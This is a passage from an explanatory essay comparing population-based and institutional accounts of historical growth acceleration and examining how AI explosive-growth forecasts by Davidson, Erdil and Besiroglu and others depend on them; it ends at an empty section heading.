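Here δ (delta) is usually negative and stands for things that wear out or get lost. Shocks have lasting effects in the model; for example, a plague that delays the invention of the wheel also delays everything that depends on wheels. He fitted the model to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of the economy therefore raises its growth rate by a bit less than half.

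This result is fairly stable. Using different dates gave values of B between 0.43 and 0.63. To test the effect of bad ancient data, he multiplied the oldest output figures by 2.7 and later ones by progressively less, which raised B to 0.62. Dividing them in the same way lowered it to 0.49. But these tests shift all the old figures in the same direction, so they don't test for an error at a single date, like the one in the example for the year 1. They also can't rule out a single jump, because that would also make B positive.

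Luck plays a huge role in the model. When Roodman ran it forward many times from 10,000 BC, half the runs reached infinity by 1527. Of twenty runs he plotted, one reached infinity before 3000 BC, while others still hadn't by AD 5000. Under the model, an Industrial Revolution a thousand years earlier or later would have been unremarkable, so the model can't help explain why it began in the eighteenth century.

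Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, also tested whether the nineteenth century fits the earlier trend. He fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated later output. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. If the model were correct, a result at least this extreme in either direction would occur about one time in ten (p ≈ 0.1), so this is weak evidence against it on its own. But when he repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, each time including the data up to the previous date, output was again above the 90th percentile. If the model were correct, output would be that high on all of any three given dates only about one time in a thousand. Since 1990, output has instead been lower than the model predicts.

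Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past, even though his model assumes a single process. But the model also treats each shock as independent of the one before, whereas real booms and slumps tend to last. If centuries of high growth often follow one another, three high results in a row are less surprising and may not indicate a break.

### How one region bends the world curve

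Christiano pointed out that world growth can seem to jump when one fast-growing region becomes a large part of the total. For example, a region might produce 1% of the world's output and grow by 2% a year while everywhere else grows by 0.1%.

| Years since the start | Region's share of world output | World growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.12 |
| 100 | 6% | 0.22 |
| 200 | 30% | 0.68 |
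| 300 | 74% | 1.51 |

World growth becomes more than twelve times as fast, even though neither part of the world has changed its growth rate. The important change happened earlier, when the region began to grow at 2%, but it barely affected the world total at the time. The rise in world growth would look sudden in a comparison of millennia and smooth in a comparison of decades.

Growth in small industries can go unnoticed in the same way. The economic historian Anton Howes, another contributor to the discussion of Garfinkel's post, noted that an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 might barely have affected total output, because most of the economy was farming. He added that the gains from any one invention eventually run out, so seemingly steady growth consists of many short, overlapping bursts.

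In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson applies similar arithmetic to the whole of human history. He treats the world economy as a combination of "growth modes", each growing at its own constant rate. The fastest is tiny at first but eventually dominates. In his preferred version, the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years and the farming economy every 909 years, while industry doubles every 6.3 years.

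Adding up four growth modes gave an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve. The closer fit is less impressive because the four modes have eight adjustable numbers, a starting size and a doubling time for each, while a simple hyperbola has only two or three. Hanson's data also include Weiss's doubtful figure of half a million.

The Industrial Revolution fits this scheme less well than the start of farming does, because even a model built from steps has to spread it over centuries. To match it, the four-mode version needs an extra mode in which output doubles every 58 years. That mode takes over in 1730, and one with a 15-year doubling time replaces it in 1903. The preferred version avoids the extra mode by letting farming and industry help each other grow. This makes the change more gradual, but industry then becomes dominant only in 2020. World output took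 19 years to double after 2000, so an industry mode with a 6.3-year doubling time was still far from dominant.

More recent work on productivity also favors steps. Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2023) finds that TFP tends to rise by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage, and that the amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% at first but only 1% once it reaches 200. Between steps, B is therefore −1, and all the acceleration comes from the steps. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) also finds that additive growth fits better than exponential growth across countries and periods. That is evidence against steady percentage growth, but it doesn't show that steps fit better than a hyperbolic curve.

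### Kremer's test for a break in 1800

Kremer tested for a jump at 1800 with a Chow test, which fits one line to the years before a chosen date and another to the years after, then checks whether the two lines fit significantly better than a single line. He found no significant break using all his population data, but he found one when he left out the years after 1960.

The shorter sample is probably the fairer test. Population growth leveled off after 1960 because of the demographic transition, not because people had fewer ideas, and including those years can hide an earlier acceleration. Kremer suggested two explanations for a break at 1800. Social and economic changes may have raised research productivity, as the institutional and cultural accounts hold. Or inventors may have come across a group of related inventions that made one another easier to find. The test can't distinguish between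 these explanations.

He also found signs of a break in 200 BC, which he thought might reflect the settlement of new land, biological evolution or chance. But his population estimates also switch from archaeology to censuses and other historical records at that date, so the apparent break may come from the change in sources.

### A sudden take-off without a sudden cause

Even a real jump in growth need not have a special cause. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, assume that people invent things by modifying one existing good or combining up to four. The airplane, for example, combined the glider with the internal combustion engine. Each possible combination has a small, fixed chance of producing something worth having:

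new kinds of goods = P × (α₁ × single goods + α₂ × pairs + α₃ × sets of three + α₄ × sets of four)

P is the general chance of success, and the α (alpha) terms make larger combinations less likely to succeed. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of goods. To simplify, suppose every combination has a one-in-a-billion chance of success each year.

| Kinds of goods | Possible combinations of up to four | Average wait for a new good |
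|---|---|---|
| 50 | 251,175 | about 4,000 years |
| 100 | 4,087,975 | 245 years |
| 200 | 66,018,450 | 15 years |

People tinker in the same way throughout, but thousands of years of near-stagnation end in an explosion of new goods. Koppl and colleagues conclude that the Industrial Revolution was bound to happen eventually, and that it happened in England largely by accident.

Bad institutions only delay the take-off in this model. The Roman writer Petronius told of a craftsman who showed the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass. The emperor had him killed, because the invention would have made gold worthless. Such rulers lower P, but as long as P is above zero, growth still explodes eventually. This result assumes that the number of goods never falls. If people can lose techniques faster than they find new ones, as may have happened in Tasmania, they could stay poor forever.

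A delay can also decide which country takes off first. In the model, raising P by 10% shortens the wait by about 9%. If one region would take off after 2,000 years, another with the same goods but a 10% higher P would take off about 180 years earlier, which is close to the gap between England and China. Institutions could therefore explain why Britain led, even if they did not affect whether an industrial revolution would happen somewhere.

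Population has no direct effect on invention in this model either. Koppl and colleagues take population from historical estimates and use it only to calculate output. This is hard to accept literally, because somebody has to try the combinations, and a few thousand people could not try 66 million of them. But the model shows that a curve much like Kremer's can arise when inventions depend only on earlier inventions.

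### Which evidence would help

The shape of the curve can rule out some theories. Growth plainly did not stay at one constant rate for 10,000 years, even allowing for errors in the data. But the shape alone doesn't show whether institutions or population caused growth to accelerate. Population could have produced a jump by reaching a threshold. Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy is large enough, or that the chance of finding one may rise with the economy's size. A change of institutions in one region could also produce a smooth rise in the world total as that region grew.

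Better data from before 1500, especially from isolated regions, could still support or weaken Kremer's account. The standard atlas gives population figures for the Americas at only seven dates between 10,000 BC and 1500. Roodman considers that series too short and uncertain to model. Counts of dated remains may eventually fill some of the gaps, if archaeologists can correct for decay and for changes in how people lived.

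Genetic data are less promising, because they measure "effective population size", which depends on how many people left descendants and how varied those descendants are. If one tribe wiped out its neighbors and then multiplied, the population could rise while the genetic measure fell.

Historians most need long productivity series like England's for other places, such as the Netherlands, northern Italy and the Yangzi delta, to identify causes. If a growing stock of shared ideas drove the acceleration, productivity should have begun to rise at about the same time wherever people could use those ideas. If it rose only where institutions, wages or culture had recently changed, the number of minds would explain much less.

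## How AI growth forecasts use the population account

Some forecasters use the long record of growth to argue that AI could make the world economy grow ten times as fast as now. They start from the population account, in which higher output led to more people and so more ideas, until the demographic transition broke the link between output and population around 1880. Income per head in the leading economies has since grown steadily at about 2% a year. AI that could do the work of laborers and researchers would restore the link, because higher output could pay for more computers.

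The fullest version of this reasoning is Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy. Davidson thought there was about a 30% chance that growth would exceed 30% a year for at least a decade, starting before 2100. He admitted that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%. He gave three arguments, which depend on history to very different degrees:

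- A feedback between people and ideas sped up growth in the past, so a similar feedback between AI and ideas should do so again.
- Economists' standard models of modern growth predict explosive growth if machines can replace workers.
- Growth has risen enormously before and nobody fully understands why, so it would be rash to rule out another rise.

### Why the birth rate matters so much

Davidson calls an input "accumulable" if higher output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because people can use output to build machines. Labor was also accumulable as long as more food meant more surviving children.

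A simplified version of Roodman's model shows the difference this makes. Suppose land has a weight of 0.1 in production, capital 0.4 and labor 0.5, and output rises by 1%.

1. Research gets 1% more resources. Because ideas get harder to find, this eventually raises technology by only about 0.25%, on a cautious estimate from American data.
2. Capital and labor also grow by 1%, which adds 0.9% to output.
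3. The original 1% therefore leads to a further 1.15%, and growth keeps speeding up.

After 1880, higher output no longer increased the supply of labor. An initial 1% rise in output now leads to a further rise of only 0.65%, including 0.4% from capital, so the feedback fades. If machines could do all the work, the labor supply would again grow with output, adding 0.5% and returning the further rise to 1.15%.

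This reasoning assumes that falling births ended the acceleration. Growth might instead have leveled off because ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson varied this difficulty widely in several models and found that growth accelerated when extra output could increase the supply of labor, but not otherwise. The models could be wrong about 1880, though. If new institutions had caused growth to rise, it could have leveled off once the leading countries had adopted them, regardless of the birth rate.

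### How much the forecast loses without the history

Davidson accepts that most research on very long-run growth describes a structural change around the Industrial Revolution, not a smooth acceleration. Roodman's model extrapolates from data going back to 10,000 BC, and its middle estimate for the start of explosive growth is 2043. When Davidson fitted the model only to the data before 1600, the estimate moved to 2951. The 2043 date therefore depends on treating the Industrial Revolution as part of an older trend. Davidson doesn't rely on that date anyway, because the model assumes that more output still leads to more people.

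The economist Matt Clancy questioned the historical comparison in *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI. Clancy agreed that growth had accelerated before, but noted that economists don't usually attribute those accelerations to a sudden influx of intelligence. Besiroglu cited Kremer's view that population and the economy sped each other up. Clancy has the stronger argument for the eighteenth century. The English record suggests that Kremer's feedback may have operated over thousands of years without causing the jump that forecasters want AI to repeat.

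Davidson's calculation gives a rough idea of what this doubt costs. He first assumed that AI could replace workers, and then reasoned as follows:

- He put 80% on theories in which ideas drive growth, partly because they fit the long historical record.
- He raised this to 90%, because some of the other theories also predict explosive growth.
- He cut it back to 80%, in case no existing theory applies to such an economy.
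- He took off a quarter for unforeseen bottlenecks, which left 60%.

If we halve his confidence in the idea-based theories to 40% and assume, as he roughly did, that half of the alternatives give the same result, his 60% estimate falls to about 47%. The historical doubt matters, but it lowers the estimate by less than a quarter. His separate judgment that suitable AI had a 45% chance of arriving by 2080 predates ChatGPT and now looks much too low.

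### Growth models that don't need the Industrial Revolution

The estimate holds up because the argument from standard growth models depends little on evidence from the distant past. At present, if the number of workers stays the same, each extra machine adds less output than the last, because eventually nobody is left to use another laptop. AI that could do the workers' jobs would remove this limit.

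Davidson adapts a model from Robin Hanson in which the number of workers is constant and capital becomes more productive at a fixed rate, say 1% a year. If capital has a weight of 0.4, output grows by 0.67% a year. If machines take over all the work and capital's weight rises to 0.9, output grows by 9% a year. This calculation does not depend on whether Parliament mattered more than population in 1760.

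Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make a similar case in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, putting the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They use history as supporting evidence, arguing that idea-based models fit both the acceleration of growth before the demographic transition and the slower growth that came with slower population growth in the twentieth century. They also say that anyone who thinks institutions are more fundamental should be less confident that adding labor will lead to explosive growth. But they find the basic argument persuasive even if its account of history is wrong.

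One of their calculations leaves out new ideas and estimates the cost of a digital worker at about $15,000, based on 2023 computer prices and a rough estimate of how much computing a brain does. At that price, output in their model grows by more than 30% a year if people save at least a fifth of their income, as people in many countries have done. If brains do ten times as much computing, the price is $150,000, and people would have to save everything they earn to reach that growth rate. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would cut the higher price to $15,000 in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots. If the equipment also wears out by 30% a year, people would need to save about 40% of their income even at the $15,000 price.

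Erdil and Besiroglu also raise a problem with consumption. As Malthus would have recognized, twice as many people can consume twice as much without anyone living better. If AI workers consume nothing that counts as output, each person has to consume far more for the economy to grow as fast, which may be difficult without new products.

Tasks that AI can't do are a bigger difficulty. The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, calculated that if AI did half of all tasks with unlimited productivity, income per head might rise by only 50%, because the remaining tasks would limit total output. Davidson assumed that people could substitute more easily between the products of different tasks, and got a fourfold increase. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which only a tenth of tasks still need people, and find that output could rise a hundredfold. That is growth of about 29%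 a year if the rise takes 18 years, but less than 5% a year if it takes a century. The growth rate therefore depends on how many tasks AI takes over and how quickly.

History can still affect these models through the numbers economists put into them. Roodman's model, fitted to data from 10,000 BC onward, implied that 1% more research resources raise technology by 1.25%, five times the figure in the example above. If that were right, growth should have kept accelerating after 1900 even without extra births, but it didn't. Davidson suspects that the historical estimate may include the effect of better institutions. He used the lower figure, so his result doesn't depend on crediting research with that effect.

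Clancy objects more generally that every growth model leaves things out, and an omission that is harmless at 2% growth may matter a great deal at 20%. Economists built and tested these models on a century in which machines never replaced workers completely. Even if AI could do most or all human tasks, Clancy put the chance of explosive growth at 10 to 20%, while Besiroglu put it at 65%. Besiroglu eventually considered anything from 25 to 75% reasonable. The argument from standard models avoids the dispute about the eighteenth century but relies on predictions about an economy that nobody has observed.

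Benjamin Jones also raised institutions in an exchange with Davidson, who had suggested that AI could raise world output a hundredfold just by giving everyone what people who spend $1 million a year already have. Jones replied that most countries don't fully use existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and he saw no account of how AI would solve those problems. Davidson answered that poor countries also lack skilled labor, which AI could supply. Weak institutions and scarce skills both matter, but Jones's objection is serious for any forecast of world output, because the places with the most room to grow are often the worst governed.

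Erdil and Besiroglu use British history to argue that governments would struggle to hold AI back. Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s until Parliament gave up in the 1840s. This is good evidence that one country can't keep a valuable technology to itself, but weaker evidence about whether governments can restrict a technology within their own borders, since many guilds had blocked new techniques locally for long periods.

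### Growth has jumped before

The argument from ignorance relies only on the fact that growth once rose a great deal. World growth went from about 0.03% a year to 0.3% and then to 3%, so Davidson thinks another tenfold rise is not absurd. Benjamin Jones objected that the ratio depends on the starting point. If growth was once close to zero, the past proportional increase was almost infinitely large, which would make any future rate seem possible. The increase we can measure with some confidence is about three percentage points. He added that 30% growth would be a different kind of change. At that rate, people would be about 700 times richer after 25 years, whereas Americans today have roughly 100 times what a person needs to survive.

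Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth, and would have been wrong. He also proposed counting only growth rates that lasted through several doublings of the economy, which rules out starting points near zero. His reply shows that we shouldn't dismiss 30% growth just because it has never happened, but it gives no reason to expect such growth.

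If institutions or culture caused the Industrial Revolution, this argument may be stronger, because growth would then have jumped for reasons that hardly anyone foresaw, and something equally unexpected could make it jump again. But nothing in the argument links the next jump to AI. If such jumps require rare political luck, the next one might also be centuries away.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, that the overall case for his forecasts would be somewhat weaker if better data showed separate periods of growth instead of a steady acceleration. The theoretical case would stand, but he would replace Roodman's curve with Hanson's growth modes. Hanson calculated that if the next mode resembles earlier ones, the economy could be doubling every two weeks or faster within a century. Karnofsky admits there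 is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a pattern. Hanson's figure rests on only two or three past transitions, so it is little more than a guess and can't support the forecasts as well as a long, smooth acceleration would have.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still uses the population account but seldom relies on it alone. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) follows it most closely. The paper starts from Malthus and sets the production of knowledge equal to the number of people times what each contributes, much like Kremer's g × p. Each person's contribution depends on the knowledge already accumulated, and the paper treats AI as a tool that speeds up the process.

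*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) discusses Kremer's findings and Charles Jones's research equation, but its subject is AI that builds better AI. It argues that accelerating progress would probably end when developers could no longer shorten the time between AI generations. We can't predict when that would be from ancient population figures. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats the arguments from idea-based models of long-run growth and from capital replacing labor. It also cites work by William Nordhaus, who looked for early signs of an acceleration in modern economic data and concluded that growth of 20% a year was at least a century away. His data end in 2014, before nearly all of the recent progress in AI.

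Other forecasts start from AI itself. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several growth scenarios from earlier studies. The fastest comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who extrapolated trends in computing power and software efficiency and suggested growth of 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. One of the slowest is based on Daron Acemoglu's work, in which AI adds about 0.12% a year. Acemoglu is a leading defender of the institutional account, but he based his low figure on how many tasks AI can do profitably and how much money that saves, not on his views about the Glorious Revolution.

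Davidson's later work moved in the same direction. It uses estimates of the computing needed to train advanced AI to forecast how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work to being able to do nearly all of it. Estimates like these are much better evidence than medieval population figures about when AI could replace workers. They don't show how much faster the economy would then grow, so forecasters still need a growth model for that.

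The table lists what each argument assumes about the past and what happens to that argument if institutions, rather than population size, started the Industrial Revolution.

| Argument for explosive growth | What it assumes about the past | If institutions were the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI restores the old feedback between people and ideas | More people sped up technology, and falling births ended the acceleration | Much weaker |
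| The long-run growth curve points to a date this century | The Industrial Revolution continued an older trend | Fails |
| Capital replaces labor in standard growth models | Nothing before 1900, but modern estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find must be roughly right | Largely unaffected |
| Digital workers become cheap enough to multiply quickly | Nothing, since it uses computer prices and saving rates | Largely unaffected |
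| Growth could jump again for unknown reasons | Growth has jumped before | As strong or stronger |
| A new growth mode is due | Past jumps followed a regular pattern | No stronger, with only two or three cases |

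## What each account implies if AI supplies the minds

Forecasts of AI-driven growth assume that AI can produce new ideas, and it now does so in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

In Kremer's simple model, ten times as many minds make technology grow ten times as fast. If AI systems count as minds, they increase p, the number who can have ideas. Mokyr describes AI more as an instrument. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Joel Mokyr* (2025), he compares it to the telescope that let Galileo see Jupiter's moons. A telescope raises g, the amount each astronomer discovers, but somebody still has to look through it, so the number of astronomers still limits progress. The Erdős result suggests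 that AI is already doing some of the work of mathematicians themselves.

The remaining accounts accept that ideas matter but predict that something else will decide how much growth follows from them.

### The same minds under different rules

On the institutional account, extra minds raise growth only as far as the rules let people use new ideas, profit from them and compete with established firms. The most relevant precedent is the Soviet Union, which spent more on research than the United States during the Cold War and had more scientists, but still fell behind. The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey repeats this point throughout *How Progress Ends* (2025), according to Science|Business' *US and China risk technological stagnation*.

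In McKinsey's *What the history of progress and innovation tells us about disruption*, Frey attributes the Soviet failure to a lack of alternative funders. A Soviet aircraft engineer whose project the army turned down had few other places to ask for money. In America, one investment firm rejected Google in 1999, but others funded it. If each backer has a 10% chance of recognizing that a strange idea is good, the chance that at least one of ten accepts it is 65% when they judge independently, but only 10% when they all follow the same committee.

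AI could have the same weakness even in a free market. A million copies of one model may all overlook the same idea, so they would add far fewer independent judgments than a million people. Frey argues that progress needs decentralization for exploring and hierarchy for producing on a large scale. AI owned by a few companies would probably be better at large-scale production than at exploring.

Entry by new firms is one remedy. Google developed the technique behind today's language models, but OpenAI brought it to the public. Frey thinks it is getting harder for new firms to challenge large ones in the United States, because large firms buy rivals to shut down their technology and spend heavily on lobbying. He adds that in Europe the cost of complying with regulation falls hardest on newcomers.

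He has been too pessimistic about the technology itself. He wrote that language models showed no signs of original thinking, which the Erdős result contradicts. He also argued that a model trained on everything known in 1900 would have concluded that people could never fly, because every attempt had failed. The Erdős result is weaker evidence against this argument, because inventing the airplane took many experiments and a mathematical proof doesn't require any.

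### Where the extra code goes

The more minds there are, the more it matters whether institutions multiply their effect or cap it. If institutions cap it, even a hundredfold increase in ideas achieves nothing in a country that has already reached the cap.

Software is the first industry where we can see which of these is closer to true. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

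| Stage of production | Output with AI tools (1 = without them) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the release figure leaves out agents that work alone, because they can't release software directly. The other two kinds of tool raised commits by about 140%, so the gap on a like-for-like basis is slightly smaller.

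Demirer and colleagues blame the stages that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0.25 is low. Take a simple case in which code and human review start out equally important:

1. If the amount of code doubles and the amount of review stays the same, finished output rises by 21%.
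2. With ten times as much code, it rises by 26%.
3. Beyond that, even unlimited code adds almost nothing.

People's time sets this ceiling, not a law or a guild, so AI could raise it by learning to review code. Demirer expects better AI to relieve some of these bottlenecks, and he advises companies to use smaller teams and move people to the later stages. If releases catch up as models improve, without firms changing how they work, the problem was a shortage of able minds. The institutional account gains support if releases catch up only in firms that reorganize. The study covers mainly public code and can't measure software that companies write for their own use, so the real rise in finished software could be larger.

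### Rules built for human speed

Defenders of the population account can reasonably reply that bad rules wasted most ideas in 1700, but rich countries now have working courts, patents, universities and capital markets. Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable?* (2026) quotes the published version of Mokyr's Nobel lecture, in which he argues that a nation with good institutions gains less and less from improving them further. In the lecture slides, Mokyr adds that the conditions behind past creativity hold "with even greater force today". For example, successful scientists can now expect far larger rewards than anyone could before 1900.

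If that is right, the number of minds may now be the main limit on progress. A country where half of all useful results already spread can at most double its progress by spreading the rest, while AI could give it a hundred times as many minds.

But an institution that never held anyone back can start to do so when it has more to handle. A drug regulator that can assess 100 applications a year but receives only 80 would not make more decisions with a larger staff. If AI raised the number of applications to 800, the regulator could still assess only 100, so ten times as many applications would lead to only 25% more decisions. Past evidence can't show where such limits lie if no economy has reached them.

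Mokyr shares this worry. He thinks institutions have usually adapted to new technology, though slowly, and compares them to species that can survive gradual changes in their environment but not sudden ones. He also sees a danger beyond slower growth, warning in Marketplace's *Nobel winner Mokyr on innovation, AI and humans messing things up* (2025) that when technology improves and institutions don't, people who are likely to misuse power get more of it.

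The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed case that institutions will limit the speed of change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and spreading those products through society, and argue that each stage has its own speed limits. According to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary, they conclude that the economic and social effects will take decades.

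In a slide presentation, Narayanan compares AI adoption to the electrification of factories, which required companies to change how they were organized. He adds that slow adoption also slows invention, because AI systems have already learned most of what they can from the internet and must now learn by doing real work, as self-driving cars did over many years. This argument is weaker for mathematics and programming, where AI can practice on problems whose answers a computer can check.

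The two have since put more weight on how much institutions must change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan still expect organizations to change more slowly than AI improves, but they call for "dramatic institutional change". In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan accepts that the framework could fail after a sudden break, such as AI that builds ever better AI, but he thinks that even then no single laboratory achievement would put everyone out of work.

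The reply and the counter-reply each seem right for different activities. The number of minds probably does limit progress in mathematics, where the rules for accepting a proof are clear and a computer can apply them. In medicine, AI might help a regulator read applications faster, but researchers running a trial still have to wait to see whether patients recover.

### Dear workers and cheap computing

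If Allen is right, AI will spread first where labor is expensive and computing and electricity are cheap. Suppose a task takes a worker an hour, and AI can do it for $5 of computing plus a quarter of an hour of a worker's time to check the result. AI then saves money only where workers earn more than about $6.67 an hour.

- **Labor costs $60 an hour:** AI and checking cost $20 together, so the employer saves $40.
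- **Labor costs $6 an hour:** AI and checking cost $6.50, so the employer does better without AI.
- **Labor costs $6 an hour and computing falls to $1:** AI and checking cost $2.50, and the employer saves $3.50.

The steam engine followed the same pattern, spreading to places with expensive coal once engines needed less of it. But AI should spread faster than the jenny did, for two reasons. A firm can rent AI by the hour instead of buying an expensive machine. The computers can also be far from the user, so a data center can run on cheap power in one country and serve customers in another, unlike an early steam engine, which had to burn its coal where it did its work.

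At current prices, AI may still be too expensive for many jobs. LaMontagne, in *AI and Productivity*, reports that MIT researchers think replacing workers on a large scale would probably cost too much. On Allen's account, this mainly suggests a delay, because machines usually become cheaper. The incentive to replace workers depends on the cost of the finished work, not the hourly wage. In Conversations with Tyler's *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth* (2026), Mokyr repeats the objection that British wages were high because British workers were more productive. Similarly, a highly paid programmer who works quickly may be no easier to replace than a low-paid one who works slowly.

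### If AI replaces labor as coal replaced land

Bouscasse and colleagues found that production in England came to depend much less on land after 1760. Coal may have contributed to this change as well as cutting fuel bills. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay based on their results, suggests that AI could free the economy from its dependence on labor in the same way. Higher output no longer increases the number of workers, so labor now limits growth much as land once did.

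Adding machines and computers raises output more when AI can do more of the work. In a simple calculation with a fixed number of workers and weights of 0.4 for capital and 0.6 for labor, ten times as many machines and computers multiply output by 2.5. If AI takes over enough work to raise capital's weight to 0.7, the same increase multiplies output by 5. If labor is no longer necessary at all, output rises tenfold.

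The essay proposes measuring how large the AI sector becomes, counting every service that AI performs, and how much labor the sector and its suppliers need. An AI company may have few employees but depend on chip designers, construction crews and power-plant workers. If AI grew to most of the economy but its suppliers still needed many people, labor would still limit growth. The essay finds no serious estimate of this labor requirement, though researchers could start on one today because it concerns the present economy.

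The comparison with coal has weaknesses. Coal replaced land mainly as a source of heat and power, while people do many kinds of work. Kishtainy (2025) notes in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that much of the economy is physical, and that AI would have to learn to cut hair and calm crying toddlers. New technology also creates new jobs, as steam and electricity did for engineers and telephone operators.

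Second, the essay suggests that replacing land could have produced the British take-off without other productivity improvements. But Bouscasse and colleagues still find productivity growth after 1810, and steam power spread too late to explain a sudden change around 1800.

Third, output in industrializing Britain grew by only 2.4% a year from 1831 to 1873, by Crafts's estimate. Growth of 30% a year would require AI to replace labor far more completely than coal replaced land.

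The essay notes that workers' share of income had not fallen much in the 2020s. Newer figures weaken that claim. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts workers' share of American nonfarm business output at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Profits per unit of output in nonfinancial companies also rose by 18.7% in a year. But workers' share had been falling, with interruptions, since about 2000, and companies that face little competition could produce the same pattern without replacing workers.

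### Hammond's case against explosive growth

Soon after Erdil and Besiroglu published their paper, the economist Samuel Hammond criticized the theory behind it and Davidson's report. Both works rely on endogenous growth theory, in which growth comes from inside the economy, for example because higher output pays for more research. Once AI replaces workers in these models, growth keeps accelerating if the weight of capital and the response of technology to research add up to more than 1. Erdil and Besiroglu put the response of technology at 0.32, so capital's weight has to exceed only 0.68.

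Hammond objects that such models give very different results just above and just below a threshold. Economists estimated the 0.32 from human research, and he doubts it would hold with vastly more researchers. He expects it to fall toward zero without a major breakthrough. He also doubts that gains in one industry add up across the economy. New ideas for making pizza may do little to improve how hamburgers are made, and people only want so much pizza.

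The objection to the narrow line is stronger against infinite growth than against a few decades of very fast growth. If new ideas contribute nothing to growth, people save a constant share of output and machines don't wear out, then with a capital weight of 0.9, the capital stock must grow 1,000-fold before its growth rate halves. With a weight of 0.7, the growth rate halves after only a tenfold increase. How long fast growth lasts therefore depends heavily on how completely AI replaces labor, and much less on which side of the line the economy falls on.

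Hammond's arguments about institutions are better. He points out that migrants from poor countries to the United States quickly close more than 40% of the wage gap with native workers, though their skills have hardly changed. This suggests technology and institutions explain much of what a person can produce. He also thinks no existing legal system could survive growth of 30% a year. China grew 10% a year or more by catching up from a low level, whereas a rich country growing that fast would have to change its laws and organizations without a model to copy. He expects AI to speed up growth considerably, but only for a time.

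### Results that people check and want

According to the cultural accounts, AI's ideas raise growth only if people can see them, can check whether they are right, and want to use them. Checking can be easy in mathematics, where a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but few other fields have a comparable method.

Elsewhere, output has often grown faster than demand for it. Demirer and colleagues cite research finding that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell. In the four large software marketplaces they studied, the number of new apps generally rose from the middle of 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase, and a growing share attracted almost no users. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones.

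Openness is also in doubt. Mokyr wants a market for ideas in which no single organization has too much power, and he worries that false claims spread as easily as true ones on social media. AI could worsen both the concentration of power and the spread of false claims. The University of Glasgow's *History shows importance of strong foundations as AI booms* (2025) similarly concludes from the year-by-year turnover of old and new technology that growth needs independent research and people willing to tolerate disruption.

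In his work on artisans, Mokyr argues that inventions achieve little without people who can install, operate and maintain them. AI adds inventors much faster than it adds electricians, so his account implies that a shortage of skilled manual workers will limit growth unless robots can do their work.

Lambert (2026) argues in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* that most people have received few tangible new goods from AI and that society resists change more than it did in earlier revolutions. Public support for AI also varies greatly between countries. Parekh (2026) describes in *AI* a poll of 34 countries for *The Economist*, in which nearly nine in ten people in Nigeria and Vietnam said AI would improve their lives. Support was lowest in the United States and Europe.

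Public attitudes toward AI offer a way to test McCloskey's theory against Allen's. If respect for innovation matters most, as McCloskey argues, firms in Vietnam and Nigeria should adopt AI sooner than their wages would suggest. Allen's emphasis on labor costs implies that American and French firms should adopt it first, even if their customers dislike it. But optimism in a poll is only a rough measure of respect for innovators.

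### What one government can stop

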